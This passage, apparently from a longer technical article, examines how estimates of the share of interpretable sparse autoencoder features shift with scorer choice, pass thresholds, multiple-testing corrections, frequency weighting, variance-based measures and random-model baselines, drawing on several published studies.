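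The differences are small partly because two kinds of error offset each other. Descriptions written from the strongest passages were more concise and specific, so they matched fewer non-activating passages but missed more of the weak activations. Broader descriptions also lost accuracy as activations weakened, but more slowly. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the strongest activations would have completely hidden the narrow descriptions' disadvantage.

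A small shift in scores can noticeably change the share of features counted as interpretable. When descriptions were written from the most strongly activating passages, a quarter of the features scored at least 0.82 on detection. When they were written from the whole range of activations, about 32% did, an estimate interpolated from the published quartiles.

Dictionary features still score higher than neurons on this stricter test. The dictionary's median detection score was 0.74, while Gemma's neurons scored 0.57 to 0.59, even after the researchers made them sparser by keeping only the most active ones on each token. The main comparison from 2023 is therefore much more robust than any particular estimate of the interpretable share.

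The scorer's ability also affects the result. Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three scorers and obtained these detection scores:

| Scorer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.70, half of the features pass with the small Llama model and roughly 59% with the large one, again by interpolation. A weak scorer can fail a good description by misapplying it, but a more capable scorer does not always raise the share. Claude's scores are more spread out than the larger Llama model's, so fewer features pass with Claude at 0.63 (about 66%, against 75%) and slightly more at 0.85 (about 28%, against 25%). On simulation, a harder task, the median score rose across the three scorers, from 0.26 to 0.29 to 0.33.

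### Several meanings in one feature

Testing a feature across its whole activation range does not guarantee that it has a single meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If the two are equally common among the positives, the description "Socrates" gets a detection score of 0.75 and "Socrates or Los Angeles" gets 1.00. The second description is correct, but the feature still has two unrelated meanings.

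Some feature descriptions combine several patterns. The better description of the "buffer" feature also covers "buff" and "Buffy". Among the five features that Cunningham and colleagues list, the highest-scoring one has a description that combines the number 5 with personal names and some nouns. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all reward accurate prediction, and they do not lower the score of a description that joins patterns with "or".

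Zhang and Wang use their example to illustrate a different problem, which arises when the test text is random. If the two triggers have a combined frequency of one in 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 640 tokens has a 94% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a description that mentions only Socrates looks perfect, as would almost any other. They direct this criticism at yes-or-no tests in general, but it doesn't apply to Paulo and colleagues' detection test, which always includes 100 activating passages.

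They propose that an SAE should supply "atomic interpretable units", meaning that each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. To test whether each feature stands for one concept, they give a judge a description of the feature and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask the judge to rank the passages by activation. Guessing gets one ranking in six right. They also sort features by dominance, a feature's average share of all the feature activity on an input, to score the heavily used features separately.

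Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. About 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction. Of the seven SAE designs, two that fix the number of active features had the largest gaps, at 5 to 6 points, and two others had no significant gap. The result held when the researchers matched features by how often they activate, allowed longer descriptions, and swapped explainers and judges.

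Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are systematically less monosemantic. But the average gap is only 2.3 points, and a wrong ranking is indirect evidence that a feature has multiple meanings. A feature could activate only on chess and still vary in strength for reasons that no short description captures. Their 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data provide better evidence, because the researchers knew the true concepts and did not need a language model as judge. In these SAEs, too, the dominant features were less likely to activate on only one concept.

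The second half of the standard also fails, but in a different way. Two features are near-duplicates if they add almost the same direction to the activation. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" rarely activate together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activation changes the output in a very similar way. Each could have an accurate description of when it activates, and the two would then count as separate successes in an interpretable share.

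## Two thresholds applied to the same features of a protein model

The choice of threshold can change the interpretable share even when the features, test passages and scorer stay the same. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 141 features once and judged each by two criteria. 61 features (43%) were interpretable by one criterion and 17 (12%) by the other.

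Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Each position in the sequence is called a residue and corresponds to a token in a language model. The SAE has 2,048 features and takes its input from layer 20 of the model's 48-layer main trunk.

### Scoring features without a description

Both criteria use intruder detection, which *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted from an older test for topic models. A judge sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder, the one in which the feature does not activate. The feature's score is the proportion of trials the judge gets right, and guessing gives 0.20.

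For the invented "degrees" feature, four passages might give temperatures while the fifth describes a harbour. The judge only has to notice that four passages share something, and nobody has to describe what they share. This removes the explainer's errors and fits Paulo and Belrose's view that a feature is interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp when it activates, even if no short sentence captures the pattern.

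In each trial, the four activating passages come from the same decile of the feature's activation strength, and the trials together cover all ten deciles. The active tokens are marked in these passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out.

To validate the method, Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They did 10 to 20 trials on most features and got 65% right on average, and 78% on the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The humans mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude's scores did not depend on patterns too obscure for people to find. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, got 27% right.

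This is good evidence that a capable model ranks features much as people do, but weaker evidence about whether a given feature should pass a threshold. If one judge scores every feature 10 points lower, the correlation stays the same but the interpretable share can fall. The human scores are also noisy because they rest on so few trials. Paulo and Belrose sorted features into five bands of 20 percentage points, from uninterpretable to very highly interpretable, rather than setting a single pass mark.

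Intruder scores also differ from scores based on descriptions. Paulo and Belrose report that, across the 56 features, the model's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

### How the protein features were tested

Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. They removed those that were active almost everywhere or in fewer than ten proteins, which left 141. Each remaining feature had 24 to 54 trials, with a median of 42.

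In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five stretches of 33 residues, with some residues marked. It also received the protein's name and up to five nearby annotations from SwissProt, a curated protein database. The intruder came from a place where a different feature activates.

The judge's settings strongly affected the results. On 20 features known to respond to a single amino acid, Claude got 17% right when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% right when the limit was 512. Without these controls, the 17% result would have looked like evidence that the features were uninterpretable.

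The marks could also have revealed the intruder. The four genuine stretches are centred on a marked residue, so if the intruder's marks are placed at random, a rule based only on the marks' positions finds it 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied a real pattern of marks from elsewhere in the feature's activations, which reduced that rule's accuracy to 20.4%. The number of marks can still differ, which leaves a smaller clue, and a rule based on that number alone is right 24.2% of the time.

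### Sixty-one features or seventeen

The more lenient criterion asks whether the judge did better than chance. If the judge is guessing, the probability of getting at least $k$ of $n$ trials right is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.2^{\,i}\, 0.8^{\,n-i}$$

A feature passes if this probability, its p-value, is below 0.05. With 42 trials, 13 correct answers give a p-value of 0.062 and 14 give 0.030. The lowest passing accuracy is therefore 14/42, or 0.333. By this criterion, 61 of the 141 features pass.

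Jedryszek and Crook use the stricter criterion for all their results. To meet it, a feature must have an accuracy of at least 0.5, regardless of its number of trials. Seventeen features meet this criterion.

The accuracy needed to beat chance depends on how many trials a feature gets:

| Trials | Fewest correct answers that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9 | 0.375 |
| 42 | 14 | 0.333 |
| 54 | 17 | 0.315 |
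| 1,000 | 222 | 0.222 |

So the threshold varies slightly between features in the same sample. More seriously, a researcher can raise the interpretable share by running more trials. A feature with a true accuracy of 0.30 has a little over a one in three chance of passing with 42 trials, but over a 90% chance with 200, even though it is no easier to understand. More trials also make a score of 0.5 or above more reliable, but they don't lower that threshold.

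### How many features pass by luck

If none of the 141 features were interpretable and the judge guessed every time, a test at the 5% level would still pass up to 5% of them, or about 7 features. (If every feature has 42 trials, the pass rate from guessing is 3.0%, or about 4 features.) Since 61 features passed, luck cannot explain most of the result. But perhaps one in nine of the passes was luck, and we can't tell which from the test.

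A false-discovery correction limits this proportion. The tutorial *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* defines the false discovery rate as the expected proportion of false positives among all the positives, rather than among all the tests. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $j$ for which

$$p_{(j)} \leq \frac{j}{N}\,q$$

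where $q$ is the highest false discovery rate the researcher will accept. The features ranked 1 to $j$ pass.

With 141 features and $q = 0.05$, the limit at rank 61 is 0.022. A feature with 14 correct answers out of 42 has a p-value of 0.030, so it could pass only if at least 84 features had p-values that small. Only 61 features have p-values below 0.05, so it fails. A feature with 15 correct answers has a p-value of 0.013 and needs 37 features at or below that value to pass. The correction therefore raises the number of correct answers required in 42 trials by at least one.

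The correction hardly changes the count of 17 features that reached 0.5. Even with 24 trials, an accuracy of 0.5 has a p-value just under 0.001, so the expected number of chance passes among 141 features is at most 0.14.

The stricter threshold is also less affected by flaws in the test. If the judge followed only the clue from the number of marks, its accuracy on an uninterpretable feature would be 0.242 instead of 0.20. At 42 trials, about 12% of such features would pass the test against chance, while about 0.03% would reach 0.5. No correction for multiple testing would fix this, because the p-values would be wrong.

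Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, argues that SAE research needs such corrections because researchers examine thousands of features and report the ones that look meaningful. He tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M for a link to the sentiment of film reviews. For each feature he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with similar correlations to the other features but no link to sentiment beyond what the features themselves carry. He then fitted one classifier to the features and knockoffs together and kept the features that outweighed their knockoffs by a set margin. The number of knockoffs that outweighed their features by the same margin estimates how many features passed by chance. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

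The method limits false positives among the features it selects but guarantees nothing about the ones it leaves out, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature for dates, for example, could be interpretable and still have no bearing on sentiment. The limit on false positives also assumes that a Gaussian distribution approximates the features' activations well enough, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero.

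### Better than chance and well described

A feature that beats chance may still be mostly baffling. As a rough model, suppose the judge recognises the pattern in a proportion $r$ of trials and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = r + 0.2\,(1 - r)$$

An accuracy of 0.333 means that the judge recognised the pattern in one trial in six, and even 0.5 means only three in eight. The p-value shows how confident one can be that $r$ is above zero, while the accuracy gives an estimate of how large $r$ is. The size of $r$ matters more for a claim that people can understand a feature.

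Neither criterion tests whether a description of the feature is correct, because the judge never sees one. Jedryszek and Crook checked this separately by having Claude describe each feature in a sentence and comparing the descriptions of the 17 passing features with known facts about the proteins. Most descriptions make two claims, one about the type of residue and one about its context. For example, "Cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs" implies that the residues the feature picks out are at zinc-binding sites more often than cysteines generally are.

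All 17 claims about residues held up, as did 11 of the 16 claims about context. One feature, supposedly for leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix, responded to those amino acids, but no more at that position than elsewhere.

| Criterion | Features | Share of 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance (p < 0.05) | 61 | 43% |
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 | 17 | 12% |
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 and context claim supported | 11 | 8% |

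The 8% is a slightly strict estimate, because one of the 17 descriptions names only tryptophan and makes no claim about context. Two of the five failures are also based on very few residues, so those claims may be true.

The gap between the last two rows is less surprising given what Claude, the judge, was responding to. A simple rule that compares only the types of the marked residues found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, against 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked residue was the same as in the genuine stretches, Claude was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. Consistently activating on one amino acid is a real and interpretable property, but the test gives little evidence that Claude recognised anything more.

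The 0.5 threshold also excludes at least one good feature. Feature 329, described as responding to zinc coordination, scored 0.42, which is above chance but below 0.5. Among histidines and cysteines, its activations were about six times as likely as expected to fall at annotated zinc sites. It is one of the 44 features that pass the first criterion and fail the second. Jedryszek and Crook did not check the other descriptions in this group, so the number that are equally good is unknown.

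### The features that enter the sample

The 12% applies to features of low to medium frequency. Jedryszek and Crook had first compared features in a higher frequency band and found almost none "crisply interpretable". A sample from that band would presumably have given a share close to zero at the same threshold. The band they then chose covers 40% of the frequency ranking, so if no feature outside it passed, the share across all frequencies would be about 5%.

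They had good reason to choose this band, because they were testing whether a feature is more likely to be interpretable if it reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, rather than estimating a share. Their first comparison found no such effect, so they moved to a band where other evidence suggested there would be one. They disclose this and warn that it affects how to read their stability results.

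Within the band, nine of the 17 most stable features (53%) reached 0.5, compared with 6.5% of the rest. Anyone who scored only the most stable features and reported the share that passed would get 53% instead of 12% from the same SAE and threshold.

### A minimum activation level

Some researchers apply a threshold to activations before scoring features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, introduced RouteSAE, which draws on several layers of a language model instead of one. They kept a passage for a feature only if the feature's activation exceeded a cutoff, and dropped features with fewer than four such passages. GPT-4o then rated 100 of the remaining features from each SAE on a scale of 1 to 5.

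Raising the cutoff left fewer features, and their ratings were better, likely for two reasons. Features that never activate strongly drop out, and the rest are judged only on the passages where they activate most strongly, which is where most features look most consistent. The second effect would raise the ratings even if the set of features stayed the same.

Shi and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 to balance the number of features against their ratings. At that cutoff, RouteSAE kept over 4,000 of its 16,384 features, with an average rating above 4.4. They call these "interpretable features", but selected them for activating strongly in enough passages, before GPT-4o had rated any of them. The average rating therefore covers only the strong activations of roughly a quarter of the dictionary.

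A fixed cutoff can also put some SAEs at a disadvantage, because activation scales differ between designs. One alternative, the crosscoder, kept only about 200 features at a cutoff of 15. Shi and colleagues suspect that a lower cutoff would suit it better and acknowledge that the comparison may not reflect its real ability. The same problem casts doubt on their claim that RouteSAE extracts 22.5% more features than the baselines.

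### Fixing the threshold before seeing the scores

Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the scores can choose what share of features to report as interpretable. With the Boltz-1 scores, they could report 43% or 12% and defend either. Even an honest researcher who knew that the zinc feature had scored 0.42 might decide that 0.5 was too strict and lower the threshold to 0.4. That would also count any other features that scored between 0.4 and 0.5, though nobody had checked their descriptions.

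Trying several thresholds also makes comparisons between SAEs less reliable. Suppose two SAEs are equally interpretable and a researcher compares their interpretable shares at ten thresholds, with a 5% chance of a spurious difference at each. If the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one spurious difference would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The comparisons use the same scores, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%. If the researcher reports only the threshold with the largest difference, readers won't know about the other nine comparisons.

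Jedryszek and Crook state that they fixed the threshold of 0.5 in advance and did not tune it. This means that the 17 features it selected did not influence the choice, but it doesn't make 0.5 the right threshold. Like OpenAI's 0.8, it is a round number. They also repeated their stability analysis at 0.4 and 0.6. At all three thresholds, scoring only the stable features took fewer evaluations per interpretable feature found.

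## Google DeepMind's chat autoencoders and weighting features by how often they fire

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that counting every feature equally can mislead, because a few uninterpretable features may activate very often. They recommended also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it activates.

The argument came out of a project to test whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model. The team trained some SAEs on chat data to give the method a fair chance, but simple linear classifiers on the model's own activations still did better. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. In a side experiment, the team compared the interpretability of several SAE designs and found that the results depended on how they averaged the scores.

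### A share of 70% that covers 8% of activations

Suppose an SAE has 100 features. Seventy interpretable ones and 28 uninterpretable ones each activate on 0.1% of tokens, and two more uninterpretable ones each activate on 40%. Over 1,000 tokens of text, one would expect the following:

| Features | Number | Activations per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, rare | 70 | 70 |
| Uninterpretable, rare | 28 | 28 |
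| Uninterpretable, frequent | 2 | 800 |
| All | 100 | 898 |

The interpretable share is 70% of features but only 70/898, or about 8%, of activations. If $p_i$ is the proportion of tokens on which feature $i$ activates, the weighted share is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau]}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Smith and colleagues averaged the scores without applying a threshold, so their version has $s_i$ in place of the bracket. Both versions describe what a person would find if they ran some text through the model and looked up the features that activated.

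The same improvement can affect the two shares very differently. Removing the two frequent features from the example would raise the share of features from 70% to 71%, but the share of activations from 8% to 71%. Removing two of the rare uninterpretable features instead would also raise the share of features to 71% but would barely change the share of activations.

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical SAE with 131,072 features. Of these, 2,304 do all the reconstruction, one for each entry of the activation, while each of the others responds to one specific pair of adjacent tokens. Over 98% of the features would be perfectly interpretable, but at most one of those could be active on any token, alongside up to 2,304 features that make no sense.

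Weighting also resolves much of the disagreement about which features to count in the denominator, because dead features have a weight of zero and features that fire too rarely to score have almost none. In the earlier example of 1,000 features, dead features helped lower the share from 60% to 45%. The drawback is that a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour also has almost no weight, even if it is the one a researcher most wants to understand.

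The weighted share is also harder to estimate from a small sample. If a dictionary of 10,000 features had the same mix as the example, 200 of them would be frequent. A random sample of 100 features would include none of those 200 about 13% of the time, and the estimated weighted share would then be about 71%. The estimate would be about 14% with one frequent feature in the sample and about 4% with four. Sampling features with probability proportional to how often they fire avoids this problem, because the unweighted proportion of sampled features that pass then estimates the weighted share.

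### How weighting changed the comparison

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared three existing designs and one new one. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, JumpReLU SAEs keep any feature that exceeds its own learned cutoff, and Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The new design was a variant of JumpReLU intended to suppress features that activate on more than about 10% of tokens.

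The standard JumpReLU penalty depends only on the average number of active features. One feature that activates on 40% of tokens therefore costs as much as 400 features that each activate on 0.1%, and training has no reason to avoid the frequent one if it helps reconstruction. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. It can be written as

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

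where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 10%, the feature at 40% costs five times as much as before, while a feature at 0.1% costs only 1% more. The penalty largely eliminated the very frequent features, and reconstruction became slightly worse at the same average number of active features.

To score a feature, a language model read a description of it and estimated its peak activation in each of a set of passages, on a coarse scale. The score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the real values. When every feature counted equally, there was no clear pattern across SAE designs, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than the JumpReLU variants.

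Weighting features by how often they fire made the results much more orderly. Nearly all the SAEs had lower scores when more features were active per token. But the new variant's scores rose again once many features were active, and the team had no good explanation for this. The new variant also tended to beat standard JumpReLU, though Gated SAEs still seemed best when few features were active.

They were also unsure that the new penalty was an improvement, because it might only split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand. But splitting alone would not raise the weighted score. If each of the two frequent features in the example became eight features that each activate on 5% of tokens, the interpretable share would fall to 61% of features (70 of 114) and stay at 8% of activations. The better weighted scores are therefore some evidence that the penalty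 did more than split features, unless narrower features are easier for the scorer to predict for other reasons.

The weights depend on the text as well as the SAE. When the team compared ways of adapting existing SAEs to chat, they measured frequency on chat data, so features common in conversation counted for more. Adapted SAEs that had some features reset to random values before the extra training scored worse than the originals, even though they were better at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues found these scores hard to interpret because they varied so much with the dataset.

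### Frequent features that have a meaning

The team was also unsure whether frequent features are a defect. Three months later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many are not. They call a feature dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens, and they studied such features mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first experiment tested whether SAE training creates dense features or finds them in the model. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model, although it doesn't show that people can understand what they reflect.

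Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than to words like "the" and "in". Near the end of the model, 21 features each promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of them activates on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A pair of other features closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair changes that uncertainty.

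Several of these features would do badly on the usual automated tests. The R feature, like EleutherAI's feature for "she" and "her", has its pattern in the output, which those tests don't examine. Detection also needs passages where the feature doesn't activate, and these are scarce for features that fire often. If a feature activated independently on 10% of tokens, only about 3% of 32-token passages would contain no activation. At 40%, there would be practically no such passages.

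Another class of features seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers used such features to steer the model's writing and asked a judge which of the two topics the output resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judge found at most 5% of cases unclear when the examples it was given came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A single description for all texts would probably fail, even if each feature consistently marks the current topic.

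Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Their work is therefore consistent with the finding by Smith and colleagues that scores fall as frequency rises, but it makes the weighted share more sensitive to judgement. If someone worked out what the two frequent features in the example do, the interpretable share would rise from 70% to 72% of features, and from 8% to 97% of activations. Because a few features can change the weighted share this much, it makes sense to study the most frequent ones individually instead of relying on a standard scorer.

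### Weighting by importance to a task

Frequency is only one measure of how much a feature matters. Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE with 131,072 features to group American companies by the descriptions in their annual reports. To find which features made the companies in each group similar, they set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the distances between those companies changed. They defined the important features as the smallest set that accounted for at least half of the total change.

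A language model described a sample of 1,000 features and was tested on them by fuzzing. It was right 62% of the time for the average feature, compared with 51% when the descriptions were random. It was right 80% of the time for the 1% of features that were important to the most groups, or 77% when the groups were formed in a second way.

When the study calls these top features "80% interpretable", it means that their average accuracy is 80%. The share of them that would pass any given threshold could be higher or lower. The average may also come from very few features, since 1% of the 1,000 sampled would be ten. Still, the gap is large, and its direction is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain these groups of companies.

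This is consistent with the finding that frequent features score worse, because the two studies ranked features differently. Molinari and colleagues used the number of company groups a feature helped to define, while Smith and colleagues used the number of tokens on which it activates. A feature could be rare in general text but decisive for distinguishing banks from oil companies. Molinari and colleagues' result applies to this task and this kind of document, and an average over the dictionary would have understated how well people can understand the features in use.

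### Shares of variance

Frequency ignores strength, so a barely active feature counts as much as one at its maximum. An alternative is to ask how much of the activation the interpreted features can rebuild on their own. If $\hat{x}_S$ is the reconstruction from a set of features $S$, the share of variance it explains is

$$V(S) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{var}(x - \hat{x}_S)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

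Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, computed this for GPT-2 small. All the prompts followed a pattern such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activation at the last token and looked for features that respond to one name as the recipient. The whole SAE explained 99.7% of the variance. The most selective name feature explained 3.4%, the top five 11.1%, the top ten 21.2% and all fifteen 30.7%.

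Munigety concludes that the interpreted features capture a minority of what the activation encodes. This is true of the features he interpreted, but the other 69% may also be interpretable. He looked only for names, and the prompts also varied in their places, objects and word order, so a feature for "restaurant" would fall in the unexplained part.

The figures also depend heavily on the task. The prompts fill a fixed sentence pattern from sixteen names, seven places and seven objects, so the choice of name is one of the few things that can vary, and name features explain a lot. In ordinary text, where the activation also varies with topic, grammar and language, the same fifteen features would presumably explain very little. The 99.7% would probably fall too, because the SAE was trained only on prompts of this kind.

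For comparison, Munigety reports that the ten strongest features on each prompt explain 84% of the variance. Those ten vary by prompt, while the name features are fixed, and most name features contribute little when another name is the answer. Some of the gap between 84% and 21% comes from this difference rather than from a lack of interpretable features.

Nor can one add up the variance that each feature explains by itself. Suppose two duplicate features each rebuild exactly half of an activation. Using one alone leaves an error half the size of the original, and so a quarter of the variance. Each feature therefore explains 75% alone, but together they explain 100%, not 150%. More generally, if $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of two features,

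$$V(u, v) = V(u) + V(v) - \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(u, v)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

Contributions sum to the total only if they are uncorrelated. One way around this is to count the variance that the interpreted features explain first, then what the remaining features add, then the error. Munigety's figures become 30.7%, 69.0% and 0.3%, which sum to 100%. But the shares depend on the order. With the duplicates, whichever feature comes first gets 75% and the other gets 25%.

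High variance doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's behaviour, either. When Munigety removed all fifteen name features, the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts. High variance also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In a synthetic test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, the most frequent ones.

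### The error that no feature covers

Munigety's reconstruction error of 0.3% is unusually small, and general-purpose SAEs leave out more. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that probably only part of SAE error consists of features that a larger dictionary would find.

A linear map from the original activation to the error, fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on another 97,000, predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The map would have failed if the error were random noise. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

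This splits the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same when the average number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part. In support of this, an SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error than one trained on the linear part, and its features were less interpretable.

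Extrapolating this pattern to larger SAEs suggests that adding features will never remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues did reduce it somewhat by using the output of SAEs from earlier layers. Both parts of the error made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

Smith and colleagues trained one classifier to detect harmful requests from the original activations and another to detect them from the SAE's reconstructions. On prompts similar to the training data, the second classifier scored only about 0.002 lower. On new kinds of prompt it scored 0.048 lower, and still 0.039 lower after they had adapted the SAE to chat. The reconstructions had lost information that the classifier needed, and no description of the features could have restored it.

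## Random models and partly random autoencoders that also score well

An interpretable share is easier to judge next to a baseline, the share that reaches the same threshold when the model or part of the SAE is random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, which removes what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model but fixed part of the SAE at or near random values, which removes some of what the SAE learned. Some of the random versions scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on trained models.

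### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control. The versions differ in the weights of their layers and in their embeddings, which are the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
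|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Fresh noise each time a token appears | Learned |

In the control, the word "small" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so a feature has no consistent input to respond to. In the other versions, including the fully random ones, "small" always starts from the same vector.

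Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, with 32 features active on each token. The researchers sampled 100 features per SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection, using the AUC. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an older result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

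Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results on two of the models. The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the model with a billion parameters, a much smaller SAE with only four active features per token was clearly worse at reconstruction, but the descriptions of its features scored about as well.

Heap and colleagues compared AUCs and did not apply a threshold, so their experiment doesn't yield a baseline share.

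### Features for single tokens

The features of the random models are mostly simple. Among the examples in the paper are features for "papers", "small" and "tasks", and one for the fragment "lat", which activated in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". (The explainer missed the pattern in the last one and wrote a vague description about nouns and adjectives in various contexts.)

To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the proportion of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, across its most strongly activating passages, the entropy is

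$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature has an entropy of zero if it activates only on the token "small", and 3 bits if it divides its activation equally among eight tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way.

The relationship between entropy and score also differed between the random and trained versions of the largest model. In the random versions, features that activated on many different tokens tended to score poorly. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, where some such features still scored well. These are the features one would hope to find, but an average over 100 features hides them.

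People who work on SAEs had suspected something like this when the first version of the paper appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to score, because a language model can easily apply the hypothesis "activates on this token". Another comment in the thread attributes the result to the evaluation method and predicts that SAE features from random networks would prove much worse on inspection.

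The thread also quotes a 2023 test by Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model and found many single-token features, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The other features activated on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. People who read the features could therefore tell the random model from the trained one. The new finding was that automated scores often fail to distinguish the two, across many layers and in much larger models.

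Harder test passages would not necessarily help distinguish random models from trained ones. A random model could easily have a feature that activates on the word "degrees" in every sense, and the description "the word 'degrees'" would stay accurate on any negative passages a researcher could find. To separate this feature from one that responds only to temperatures, a researcher has to look at what the description covers as well as how accurate it is.

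### Why random weights leave something to describe

Text is sparse to begin with. Any passage uses a tiny part of the vocabulary and touches on few subjects. Suppose an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few active causes, listed in a sparse vector $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions of the causes and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ produces

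$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Only the directions of the causes in $z$ have changed, so an SAE trained on the output can still find the causes, even though the layer has learned nothing.

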